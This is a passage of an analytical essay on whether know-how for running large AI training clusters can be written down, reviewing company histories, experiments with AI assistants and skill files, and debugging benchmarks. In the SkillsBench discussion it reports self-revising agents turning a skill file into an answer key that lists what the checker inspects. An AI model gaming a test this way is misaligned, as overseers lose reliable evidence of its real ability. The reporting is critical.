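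| DeepSeek on Ascend chips, 2025 | Presumably its own and Huawei's | Skilled at training, but on other chips | Huawei engineers in the office | No successful training run | Weaker chips and software; Nvidia chips to fall back on |
| Ding's start-up | Over 2,000 pages from Google | Ding | None known | No product | No sign of a serious attempt |
| Academics copying AlphaFold 2 | Limited public information | Academic researchers | None known | Came close in seven months | Far smaller than a language model |
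| BLOOM | Public research and software | Engineers from earlier, partly failed runs | Weeks of help from Microsoft and NVIDIA | A finished model | Impossible to separate the help from the documents |

None of these groups trained a large language model from documents alone. That matches Collins's result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company about to spend millions of dollars on a training run has good reason to get any help it can, even if the documents are good enough. The cases also show that contact with experienced engineers can fail, and that experience with one kind of cluster only partly carries over to another.

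### What companies pay for

Companies behave as if experienced people are worth a lot. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. The leading labs often hire researchers away from one another. Ding started copying documents when a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him as its chief technology officer.

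These salaries reflect more than tacit knowledge. Junior researchers have had little time to acquire any, so a company that pays twice as much for them is probably paying for ability, or to stop them from going elsewhere. Experienced people bring tacit knowledge, but they also bring ideas that they could easily explain, and a reputation that attracts investors and other recruits. A company may also hire someone mainly to prevent a rival from hiring them.

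Pay also depends on the size of the company's computing budget. An engineer who reduces waste enough to cut computing costs by 1 percent saves $10 million a year at a company that spends $1 billion, but only $1 million at one that spends $100 million. The bigger company can afford to pay far more for the same skill, even if the engineer learned it entirely from a book.

Tay's career shows how hard it is to tell why a company hired someone. Google rehired Tay after a year and a half, and one of its recruiters had stayed in touch for most of that time. Google can't have needed Tay to explain how it trains models. It may have wanted Tay's experience with less reliable machines, but Tay returned to do research, so research ability seems a more likely reason.

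Engineers on loan are somewhat better evidence of tacit knowledge than high salaries, which may be paid to take someone from a rival or to hire a famous name. Huawei presumably sent a team to DeepSeek because it thought manuals and telephone calls would not be enough. But it also badly wanted a well-known lab to succeed with its chips, and may have sent the team partly to show a customer that it mattered.

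A more direct test would compare how well a cluster ran before and after an experienced team joined. The companies have those figures but have little reason to publish them.

### A lag of a few months

The leading companies' rivals seem to keep up fairly well. They should find this very difficult if the leaders depend on know-how that is hard to move. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by some months. Epoch AI finds that this lag has been roughly constant, although the leaders have had much more practice on the largest clusters. Know-how doesn't account for all of the lag, because, as Epoch AI points out, a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

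In *How useful is the information you get*, a blog post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Buck and Anders also doubt that the companies have much "secret sauce". Buck estimates that working inside a leading AI company would be about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and staff at the companies gave Buck similar estimates. As evidence, the post cites the small gap between open and closed models, even though open-weight developers have less computing power and worse data.

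The estimate is about information that helps to make AI safe, though, and a crystal ball would supply only things that someone could write down or say, not an engineer's sense that a training step is too slow. Buck is also an unusually well-informed outsider, who talks to company researchers all the time and hears a lot of gossip. Someone with only the published papers would presumably be further behind. The inside knowledge that Buck and Anders consider most important is partly practical: how companies train current models to behave well, what tends to go wrong and what they do about it.

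Companies can also misjudge what their rivals know. OpenAI was secretive at first about training models to reason step by step, but Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. A company that makes this mistake may guard common knowledge and casually mention something valuable.

Collins would also expect a short lag in an industry where people change jobs and talk to one another so much. Epoch AI lists gossip, staff moves and reconstruction from public information among the ways that new methods spread. The open-weight lag can't show which matters most. If researchers stopped changing jobs and talking to one another and the lag stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that documents are enough.

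Rivals can also copy what a model does without learning how its makers trained it. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored only 28.9 percent.

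Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, a Chinese company, may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch guesses from limited evidence that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several times. Buck and Anders acknowledge in a footnote that the gap in capabilities therefore understates how far the open developers' own methods lag. A developer learns nothing from distillation about dead network adapters or when to stop a run. It still needs a working cluster and, if it wants strong reasoning, probably has to build its own system for training models by trial and error.

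Epoch AI doubts that any of this fully makes up for a large shortage of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A shortage of chips can push a lab to find more efficient methods, but the leading labs also have good researchers and can copy published ideas as easily as anyone else. Both Chinese companies still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so even with papers, gossip and the outputs of stronger models, they have to learn a lot for themselves.

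A good model also doesn't show how efficiently its makers ran their cluster. The time a training run takes is roughly

t = C / (n · p · u)

where C is the number of calculations it needs, n is the number of chips and p is the most calculations that each chip can do per second. The last term, u, is the share of that capacity that goes into useful training. It falls when machines break or wait for one another, so it depends a lot on how well engineers run the cluster.

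Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took. That suggests an efficient method, but the count leaves out the time chips spent idle. Suppose two teams each do this much training on 2,000 chips that can each manage 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The team that uses 40 percent of the capacity finishes in 58 days, while the team that uses 30 percent needs 77 days and, at $2 per chip per hour, spends about $1.9 million more. The two models could be equally good, and an outsider could not tell from their benchmark scores which team was better at running a cluster.

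## Experiments on passing expert know-how to and through AI systems

Experiments can separate the effect of documents from that of experienced people, which company histories can't do. Researchers can give some people or AI systems one kind of help and compare them with others who don't have it. The best such experiments come from customer support, maths tutoring, judgments of writing and code, and general computer tasks. Together they provide evidence on codifying know-how, on learning by AI systems, and on whether beginners need an apprenticeship.

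### Customer-support workers with an AI assistant

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered small American businesses' technical questions by text chat for a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines. A chat took about 40 minutes, mostly spent working out what was wrong, so the job somewhat resembles diagnosing faults in a training cluster.

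The company gave some of these workers an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Its developers trained it further on past chats labelled with their outcomes. They gave extra weight to chats by the top performers, so nobody had to explain what the top performers did. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to internal documents, and the worker could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

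Workers got the assistant at different times, partly because only two people were available to train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each worker's results before and after getting it with those of colleagues who didn't have it at the time. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison. But the effect was at least as large when the comparison used the date anyone on the worker's team first got access.

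With the assistant, workers solved 15 percent more problems an hour, up from an average of about two. The least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in problems solved per hour, but they solved the problem in a slightly smaller share of their chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Newcomers who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that others took eight to ten months to reach.

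Some evidence suggests that low-skilled workers took on the experts' patterns. On a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, the similarity between the chats of high- and low-skilled workers rose from 0.55 to 0.61. That is a fairly large change, since a top worker's own chats from before and after the assistant was introduced scored only 0.67. But pasting in the assistant's suggestions makes everyone's writing more alike even if no one has learned anything.

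Outages are a better test of learning. When the assistant failed for minutes or hours, workers who were used to it still finished their chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they had it. The benefit was small in outages one month after they got the assistant and larger after three months, and it appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. This looks like real learning, but outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. Workers also seem to have gained more during outages than when the assistant was working, when their chats were only 10 to 15 percent shorter, which would be strange unless the chats during outages happened to be easier.

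Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran a randomized experiment with an AI assistant at Alibaba, whose support workers deal with returns, refunds and late deliveries. The assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Workers who had it were faster and got better ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. The weakest workers again gained the most. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers came back. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once. For a cluster, recurring problems are a more important measure than speed or ratings, since a quick but wrong diagnosis wastes a restart.

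The software company's assistant is good evidence that an AI system can learn something useful from records of experts' work when nobody has written the skill down. The study also suggests that beginners can pick up part of an expert's practice without sitting beside one. It is unclear how large a part, because the assistant also linked to documents, and some of the gain may have come from faster searching.

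The top workers followed more of the suggestions over time, although the quality of their work had slipped a little. Their chats also help train later versions of the assistant. If they stop working out their own answers, those versions will have less to learn from, much as Catrinescu's model predicts for firms in general.

### Rules drawn from tutors' replies

A support assistant keeps what it has learned in its weights, where nobody can read it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write out experts' rules for people to read. They gave 320 excerpts from online maths lessons for young children to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The researchers asked the model to extract the experts'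 way of thinking. Their benchmark was a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave them different kinds of guidance, and asked each to reply to five mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained, with 85 to 99 for each kind of guidance. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and the table shows the average of the two scores relative to the experts' replies.

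| Guidance | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Rules GPT-4o wrote without seeing any lessons | 0.48 |
| Rules GPT-4o wrote from the lessons, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The framework from the interviews | 0.43 |
| Rules GPT-4o wrote from the lessons, with no limit | −0.09 |

The results are less impressive than the title, which suggests that the model put into words something the experts could not. Nearly all of the advantage of the model's rules over the interview framework was in caring, and the difference in usefulness wasn't significant. The second rule was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 percent of the people who had these rules opened with something like "Good try". In the interview framework, encouraging the student is one of about ten strategies to choose from. Any of the experts could surely have said "start with praise". The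 framework also reads more like a scheme for classifying replies than advice to a beginner, so a page of tips written by the experts would have been a fairer comparison.

Cho and colleagues came close to this comparison in a separate test, in which GPT-4o wrote the replies. General tips on correcting students, taken from two college websites, did about as well overall as the rules from the lessons, but the lesson rules produced replies that scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness. This is the best sign that the model had found something specific to teaching maths. Usefulness was harder to score than caring, though. When eight human tutors rated 40 of the replies, their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness.

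With one to three lessons, the model's rules gave erratic results, at or below the experts' level. With many more lessons, the results rose above that level and then stopped improving. The method needs a capable model. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker one, did not benefit from its own rules.

The study is mainly about codification, and it shows that a model can write down useful knowledge that experts leave out or list without emphasis in interviews. In Collins's terms, this knowledge is at most unrecognized, and the experts may simply not have mentioned it.

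The design would be easy to copy on a cluster. Logs seldom record how a newcomer and a veteran would each respond to the same reading, but a company could show both of them saved graphs from past faults and ask for their next step. A model could then compare the answers, and might find that veterans check one particular reading first, a habit they had never thought worth mentioning.

### Preferences that written criteria miss

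A model may learn more from experts' work than it can put into rules. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much more. They gathered 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including jokes, short stories, academic papers and computer code, with records of how people had judged them, such as which jokes readers voted for, which papers won prizes and which code changes a project accepted. From these they made 42 prediction tasks.

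Spangher and colleagues built three predictors of people's verdicts on texts for each task. The first used only programs that check a text automatically, for instance by running the tests on a code change. The second added written criteria, such as whether a code change has a single purpose, and used a language model to judge each text against them. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and people's verdicts. Their term for anything this model predicts beyond the written criteria is the "articulability gap".

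To score a predictor, they took the chance that it ranks a text people preferred above one they didn't, so that guessing scores 0.5. If W is the score with written criteria and T is the trained model's score, the criteria capture this share of what the trained model can predict:

share = (W − 0.5) / (T − 0.5)

In predicting readers' votes on stories in an online writing forum, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model scored 0.792. The criteria therefore captured 57 percent of the trained model's margin over 0.5 (0.165 / 0.292). They captured at least 85 percent in code, maths, journalism and law, although some individual coding tasks had gaps of up to 28 percent, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and academic peer review. When the two disagreed about which of several papers would be highly cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the written criteria.

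Adding more criteria, wording them better and using stronger models as judges did not close the gap. Spangher and colleagues nevertheless avoid calling the gap tacit knowledge. A language model proposed the criteria, or the researchers collected them from existing guidance and rules. No expert wrote any for the study, and an experienced editor might have done better. The size of the gap also depends on how thoroughly the researchers remove misleading clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. On the story task, removing them lowered the trained model's score from 0.79 towards 0.73. If W stayed at 0.665, the written criteria would capture about 72 percent instead of 57.

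This is fairly strong evidence that an AI system can learn things from people's verdicts that a good set of written criteria leaves out, but much weaker evidence that nobody could write those things down.

The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in a judgment, as one might expect if such judgments rely partly on what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Only a few people decide whether to interrupt a training run, so if the pattern holds there, written criteria might capture most of how they decide. But that extrapolates a long way from jokes and academic papers. Training on verdicts also requires a lot of them. The tasks in this study averaged more than 60,000 texts each, and no company decides whether to stop a run nearly that often.

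### Skill files written by people and by agents

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files. People can give it know-how in a skill file, which is more or less a runbook for an AI system. The file contains written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts, and the agent reads them when it needs them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested agents on 87 tasks with automatic pass-or-fail checks, from office work to cybersecurity. They ran 18 combinations of a model and the software around it, with and without skill files that people had written. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On a task that involved detecting network intrusions, agents never succeeded without the file but succeeded 81.5 percent of the time with it.

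Short and medium-length files raised pass rates by around 20 points. The longest files raised them by less than one point, though only five tasks had files that long. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did slightly worse with the files, for instance because a file prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked. Someone who tries to write down everything about a cluster could easily produce files with the same problems.

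The average gain probably overstates how much an ordinary runbook would help an agent, because Li and colleagues had rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and the agents already had the right files. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that, on 84 of the same tasks, the benefit dropped substantially when agents had to choose which files to use. In some tests, they had to search a collection of 34,000. An engineer trying to match Amazon's slowdown to an entry in Imbue's list would have the same difficulty.

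Agents were bad at writing these files for themselves. Li and colleagues tested this separately on three combinations. In one session, an agent looked at a task and wrote skill files without solving it. A new session then attempted the task with only those files. Pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no files, whereas files written by people had raised them by 18 to 25 points on the same combinations.

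It isn't entirely clear why the agents' own files did harm. In most of the runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, the agent never opened the files, which explains why they didn't help but not why results got worse. In some runs, writing the files took effort away from the task. In others, the files contained errors presented as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, which made the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand, though the benchmark's checker was later changed to accept that reading too. The harm was also much smaller in an earlier version of the benchmark, at 1.3 points according to *SoK* (2026). The safer conclusion is that the files didn't help, as one would expect, since an agent that hasn't yet tried a task can only write down what it already knows.

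Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, let agents try the task first. If the check failed, an agent worked out which instructions in its file it had followed and which it had ignored, revised the file and tried again, up to five times. Agents using GPT-5.5 solved 39 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks without a file, 35 with the first file they wrote and 59 after revisions. Two other models improved by about as much.

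Some of this improvement must come from more attempts. The revisions led to success on 24 of the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its first file. An agent that learned nothing but had a 12 percent chance of success on each of five new attempts would solve about as many, since 1 − 0.88⁵ is 47 percent. Two rival methods of revising the files also allowed five rounds and solved 52 tasks each, so the careful diagnosis seems to have added about seven solved tasks.

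The agents also revised each file for the same task they were tested on, so a file could become an answer key. Li and colleagues found that this had happened in the clearest success among the self-written files, where the agent had listed the exact items the checker would inspect.

These experiments confirm that people can write down some know-how in a form that an AI system can use. They also suggest that an AI system can write its own instructions after practising against a reliable check. They don't test knowledge that people can't write down, because the benchmark included only tasks for which someone had managed to write a file.

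### How often a rare fault turns up

Most of these methods need plenty of examples and a quick way to score them, and customer support has both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had 3 million chats, most of which ended within an hour or so with a recorded outcome. Even rare customer-support problems came up often compared with problems on a training cluster. The tenth of chats on the rarest topics would be around 300,000 conversations, though spread across many topics. The assistant reduced chat time by about 10 percent on the most common topics, 14 percent on moderately rare ones and 11 percent on the rarest. It made no suggestions when it had too little data on a topic.

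A rough calculation shows how different a training cluster is. The number of usable examples of one particular fault that an organization sees in a year is

E = G · r · w · p · c

The values below are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a large company:

- G, the number of GPUs in thousands, is 10, and all of them are training all year.
- r, the number of interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per week, is 5, which is in line with the published records.
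- w, the number of weeks, is 52.
- p, the share of interruptions that this fault causes, is 1 in 1,000.
- c, the share of those cases in which engineers confirm the cause, is one half. Lablup's engineers did better than this, but a rare fault is presumably harder to pin down.

The calculation also assumes that the fault always interrupts the run, and that the cluster changes so little during the year that an example from January still applies in December.

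With these numbers, the organization has 2,600 interruptions a year. On average, the fault causes 2.6 of them, and the engineers confirm 1.3. If the cases are independent, there is a 27 percent chance of a year without a confirmed example. The table shows how this chance changes with cluster size and the rarity of the fault.

| GPUs | 1 in 100 interruptions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
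| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 130 | 13 | 1.3 |

At 1.3 examples a year, it would take about 246 years to collect as many as Cho and colleagues gave their model. A company with 100,000 GPUs would need 25 years, and would have replaced the cluster several times by then.

Of these numbers, p is the least certain, partly because it depends on how finely one divides the faults. Dead network adapters may be fairly common even if those that slow a run by only 3 percent are rare, and a model that treated them as one fault could learn from all of them. But a count of interruptions leaves out any fault that slows a run without stopping it. One bad machine can also produce the same fault several times, as gpu071 did at Lablup, and a model learns less from three examples on one machine than from three on different machines.

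Scoring is also harder on a cluster. A support worker usually knows by the end of a chat whether the problem is solved. Cluster engineers often replace a machine and restart the job at the same time, so if the speed returns, they may not know which change helped. Some of Imbue's slow runs recovered after any restart. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that they studied a fairly stable product, and that an assistant might keep recommending outdated practices where things change quickly. This concern applies to clusters, where network software and GPUs change quickly.

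An AI system could still learn about rare faults, but learning from past cases, as the support assistant did, will work best for common ones. For a rare fault, one good explanation may help more than a hundred unexplained examples. Only one technician had to solve the problem for Xerox's database to include the tip about the 50-cent fuse. With a single skill file, agents went from never detecting the network intrusions to usually detecting them.

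Engineers have the same shortage of examples. If six of them share the on-call weeks equally, each will deal with a confirmed case of this fault about once every four and a half years, which may be longer than the cluster lasts. Most will know about the fault only because a colleague told them or wrote it up, and an AI system can also read the write-up.

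## Tests and working use of AI on training-system faults

An AI system that can't explain a stalled training run may lack either skill or a fact that everyone on the team knows, such as which machines a technician opened yesterday. Better training might improve its skill but wouldn't give it the fact, which only someone at the company can supply. Most published tests don't distinguish between these two causes of failure, though some of their details help to separate them.

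### Problems that held up OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in March, describes OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which tests models on 20 research and engineering problems that OpenAI's own staff had faced. Each problem took a team more than a day to solve and delayed a major project for at least that long. Some influenced the outcome of large training runs. The model has to explain, for example, an unexpected loss of speed, strange training metrics or a subtle bug. It works in a container, a sealed-off computing environment, with code, logs and experiment data from the time. OpenAI doesn't mention giving it runbooks or staff messages.

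GPT-5.2-Codex had the best score, 8.33 percent. OpenAI presumably averaged several attempts at each of the 20 problems, since 8.33 percent of 20 isn't a whole number. Three attempts at each problem would give this figure if five of the 60 succeeded.

OpenAI later dropped the test. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that some of the problems were "not solvable under test conditions". OpenAI's staff had solved every problem, so they must have had something that the container lacked. Perhaps they could run a new experiment, had a colleague to ask, or remembered a recent change, such as the hardware replacement that left Lablup short of licensed machines.

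Missing information probably doesn't explain the whole score, though. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 20 problems were unsolvable. If 5 were, the best model solved 11 percent of the rest, and if 10 were, it solved 17 percent. Even if 15 were, it failed on two-thirds of the other 5.

The replacement test, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. Experienced researchers had taken hours to days to fix them. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 percent in September 2026, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. That score is still below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, a level it equates with a good mid-career research engineer.

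The 8 and 78 percent scores, six months apart, are not directly comparable, because the second test used a newer model on different and perhaps easier bugs. OpenAI had also just learned to watch for problems that nobody could solve from the files. The second test had only 41 bugs. If they are a random sample of such bugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 88 percent. Six of the tasks involve finding misaligned behaviour or badly built training environments, which is quite different from finding a dead network adapter.

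In another of OpenAI's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model on one GPU. A run on one GPU has no stragglers and no network between machines, so OpenAI warns that a good result doesn't show an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". It had given the same warning about GPT-5.6.

OpenAI tests tacit knowledge more directly in biology. For a test described in the GPT-5.4 card, scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and could not be found online. They introduced realistic mistakes, described the failed results and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts with PhDs also took the test, and the expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4 percent. The experts presumably had plenty of general skill, so many of their wrong answers may come from never having used that particular procedure.

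A test on cluster faults needs a human score like this. OpenAI's staff solved their 20 problems with access to the real system, so their success is weak evidence of how they would have done in the container.

### Bugs with enough evidence to solve them

To rule out unsolvable problems, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, collected 120 real failures from 11 distributed systems (programs that run across many machines), keeping only those that someone could diagnose from the original bug report and the evidence with it. The programs do jobs such as storage, coordination and stream processing (handling data as it arrives), not model training. All the failures were caused by code, not by hardware faults such as a loose cable or a failing GPU.

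An agent gets the report, any logs or error traces that came with it, and the code from before the repair. It has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people independently marked the correct blocks, then resolved their disagreements. Half of the blocks are no more than about four lines long, and nearly half of the failures involve more than one block.

GPT-6 Astra found 72.6 percent of the faulty blocks on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Astra identified the right file more often, 86.1 percent of the time. Fewer than half of the blocks it listed were actually faulty, so an engineer would still have to work out which ones were.

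Since each report contains enough evidence, most failures on this test should come from a lack of skill. Each agent tried every bug three times, and Astra's score varied by more than 20 percentage points between attempts on 14 of the 120 bugs. Astra had the same files each time, so missing information can't explain these differences.

The agents' successful and failed attempts sometimes differed only slightly. One failure occurred in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other programs, and a log contained the crucial error. In successful attempts, the agents searched the log for the word "Exception". In failed attempts, they read particular lines or searched for messages about elections, in which the machines choose a leader, and found irrelevant errors. A runbook could easily include the instruction "Search for exceptions before anything else", and it would be worth testing whether that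 line makes the agents more consistent.

Agents also tended to stick with their early guesses, which Jiang and colleagues call tunnel vision. Another ZooKeeper report was mostly about the quorum, the group of machines that must agree before a change takes effect. Agents went straight to the folder of quorum code and searched only there, but the bug was in the folder above. Of 124 recorded attempts, only 21 percent ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent opened.

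That figure may not apply to the newest models, because 103 of the 124 attempts used an agent program that Jiang and colleagues ran only with two older OpenAI models. People have tunnel vision too. Tencent's operations staff, for example, scheduled a network repair when the fault was in computation.

Even on this test, Astra did much better when the bug report contained more information. Among bugs with no usable error trace, it found 94.8 percent of the faulty blocks when the report named the faulty method (a named piece of code) and 65.6 percent when the report named no relevant code. Anyone who could name the method had already done part of the diagnosis. But the two groups contain different bugs, and the ones where people could name the method may have been easier. Running the agent again on the same reports with the name deleted would show how much the name itself helps.

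Jiang and colleagues made one comparison of this kind, on 66 reports that didn't give the exact file or function. The AI found 21 percent of the faulty functions without access to the code and 47 percent with it. Without the code, it may have been drawing on what it had learned from public software and discussions of it. That knowledge would help less with a company's private training code.

A poor diagnosis can be worse than none. In a trial on six bugs, an agent edited the right block of code in half of its attempts when given a good diagnosis, in 11 percent when given none, and never when given a poor one. Six bugs is far too few to rely on, but the result is plausible.

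### Finding the odd machine out

When hardware is new, few people have experience with its faults. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes training a large model on 2,048 accelerators of a recent type that had many undocumented faults. In the early months, with more than 1,600 accelerators in use, the cluster averaged 5.5 disruptions a day. Some disruptions produced no clear error code, and some jobs hung.

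The team built a group of AI agents to find the machine causing an unfamiliar fault. One agent suggests where to look, for example at the network. Another writes and runs code that compares each machine's readings with those of the other machines in the job, and with its own from earlier healthy runs of the same work. A third judges whether the evidence points clearly to one machine. If so, the system removes the machine and checks whether the job recovers. Otherwise, that agent says what is unclear and the search starts again.

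The agents need both comparisons, as a simple version of the arithmetic shows. The distance of a reading x from normal is

z = (x − m) / s

where m is the average of the readings used for comparison and s is their usual spread. Suppose that a calculation takes 92 milliseconds on most machines, with a spread of 4, and one machine takes 104. Compared with its peers, that machine scores 3, which looks suspicious. But if it has always taken about 103 milliseconds with the same spread, it scores only 0.25 against its own history. The machine may be slow, but it is probably not the reason that the run got worse this morning.

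A case from July 2025 combined the two comparisons. A job stopped because an invalid calculation had turned its measure of error into "not a number", and the problem spread so fast that many machines reported it. The agents first picked out seven suspicious machines. Logs and readings from recent jobs then narrowed the seven down to one, and the team confirmed the diagnosis by isolating that machine.

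A separate group of agents writes rules so that the cluster can recognize the same fault next time. The system first looks for the measurements that differ most between the faulty job and normal ones, and finds past jobs that looked similar but had a different cause. One agent then writes a rule as code. A second runs the code and repairs any errors. A third tests the rule on examples that the others haven't used. If the rule does worse than the previous version, the third agent sends it back with the misclassified cases.

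*SIGMA* gives the example of a memory error that can come from a mistake in a user's program, which does no harm to later jobs, or from failing hardware, which does. The log messages are similar in both cases. In three rounds, which took less than an hour, the agents found a rule that distinguished the two causes by combining the messages with memory readings. They could do this only because the team had past cases with known causes, so somebody had already made the distinction many times.

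The average time to get a job running again fell from 2.5 hours in March 2025 to about 10 minutes in July, and by then the system handled 98 percent of hardware failures without human help. *SIGMA* attributes the faster recovery to automatic, rule-based detection. According to an appendix, the AI agents were not yet running on the live cluster, and engineers used them offline. The agents may have helped to write some of the rules, but most of the improvement looks like the result of ordinary automation. Microsoft also chose the two cases as successes and doesn't say how often the agents were wrong.

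Comparing machines doesn't help when they all have the same problem. *SIGMA* lists three such failures: a numerical bug in the attention code, unsuitable training settings, and bad starting values for part of the model. They took 4, 11 and 14 days to diagnose, and removing a machine would not have fixed any of them. They seem much more like OpenAI's 20 problems than like a broken GPU. Microsoft doesn't report trying the fault-finding agents on them.

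Language models helped the Microsoft team find two causes of uneven training speed that it hadn't known about. One was the badly timed garbage collection that Imbue had written about. The other was leftover data from earlier jobs, which filled the machines' memory until the operating system interrupted training to free space. Fixing both raised the average speed from 85 to 98 percent of the peak.

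Nobody can tell whether the model's information about garbage collection came from Imbue's guide. The training software already had an option for controlling it, so the problem was hardly secret. But a team of specialists learned of it only from a language model, though an engineer who had seen the fault elsewhere could also have told them.

### From an alert to a cause

Tencent's engineers still had to confirm the causes of faults their tool detected. In one job on about 4,000 GPUs, some training steps suddenly took tens of times longer than usual, and the tool raised an alert but couldn't identify the cause. Zhou and colleagues report that the engineers found one calculation that had taken 6.3 seconds, compared with 0.1 to 0.16 seconds for similar ones. The GPU had been idle for most of that time. The training logs contained messages about compilation, which turns code into a form that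 the GPU can run.

The engineers traced the delays to the software compiling a new version of its attention code for each new image shape in the training data. It kept the compiled versions only in memory, so it lost them every time a process restarted. The engineers compiled code for the likely shapes before training and saved the compiled versions to disk, and the delays disappeared. Replacing a machine would have made the delays worse, because the restart would have cleared the memory.

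Zhou and colleagues are now trying AI agents to diagnose faults. The agents receive the tool's alerts, the layout of the job across the GPUs and patterns from past faults, and can use tools to investigate further. Early experience suggests they cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many cases this is based on or how many of the diagnoses were correct.

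An agent doesn't need to be right very often to save time, as long as mistakes are cheap. Let h be the minutes that an engineer needs for a diagnosis and a the minutes that the agent needs. The agent is right in a share q of cases, and each wrong answer costs r minutes for a pointless restart, after which the engineer takes over. If the engineer is always right, trying the agent first saves time on average when

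a + (1 − q)(r + h) < h

If the engineer takes 30 minutes, the agent takes 3 and a restart takes 10, the agent needs to be right only about a third of the time to reduce the average delay. This may be why companies use agents whose accuracy they haven't published.

The calculation assumes that a restart quickly shows whether the agent was right and does no other harm. Neither was true of the compilation problem. Also, if a run has lost only 3 percent of its speed, as Amazon's had, a restart takes far more training time than it could save in the next few hours.

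### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI says more than most developers about how its staff use agents on their own systems. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human working day. In January the agents were used mainly to write code, but their use for monitoring runs and giving technical help has grown noticeably since then.

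OpenAI's strongest statement on this subject is that agents "excel at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure". It describes this as anecdotal, but some of its measurements are consistent with it. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, and attendance has fallen so far that one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they ask them instead.

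These figures show that researchers ask each other for help less often. This suggests that much of what people used to explain at office hours was in the code, documents or logs, or that the agents could work it out. The figures don't show that the agents' answers are correct, because people may prefer a quick answer that is usually right to waiting for a colleague.

Fewer office hours also mean fewer chances to overhear how someone else solved a problem. But a session with an agent leaves a complete record, which a conversation at office hours usually doesn't. A company could learn a lot from the sessions where the agent failed and the researcher had to explain something.

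OpenAI already collects some data on how often agents succeed and need human help. Their success rate rose from January to July on tasks of several lengths. Another AI agent classified the results. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The published figure combines cases where a researcher corrected the agent's reasoning with cases where the researcher supplied information the agent had no way to get. Sorting the interventions into these two groups would be an easy way to find out how much local information the agents lack.

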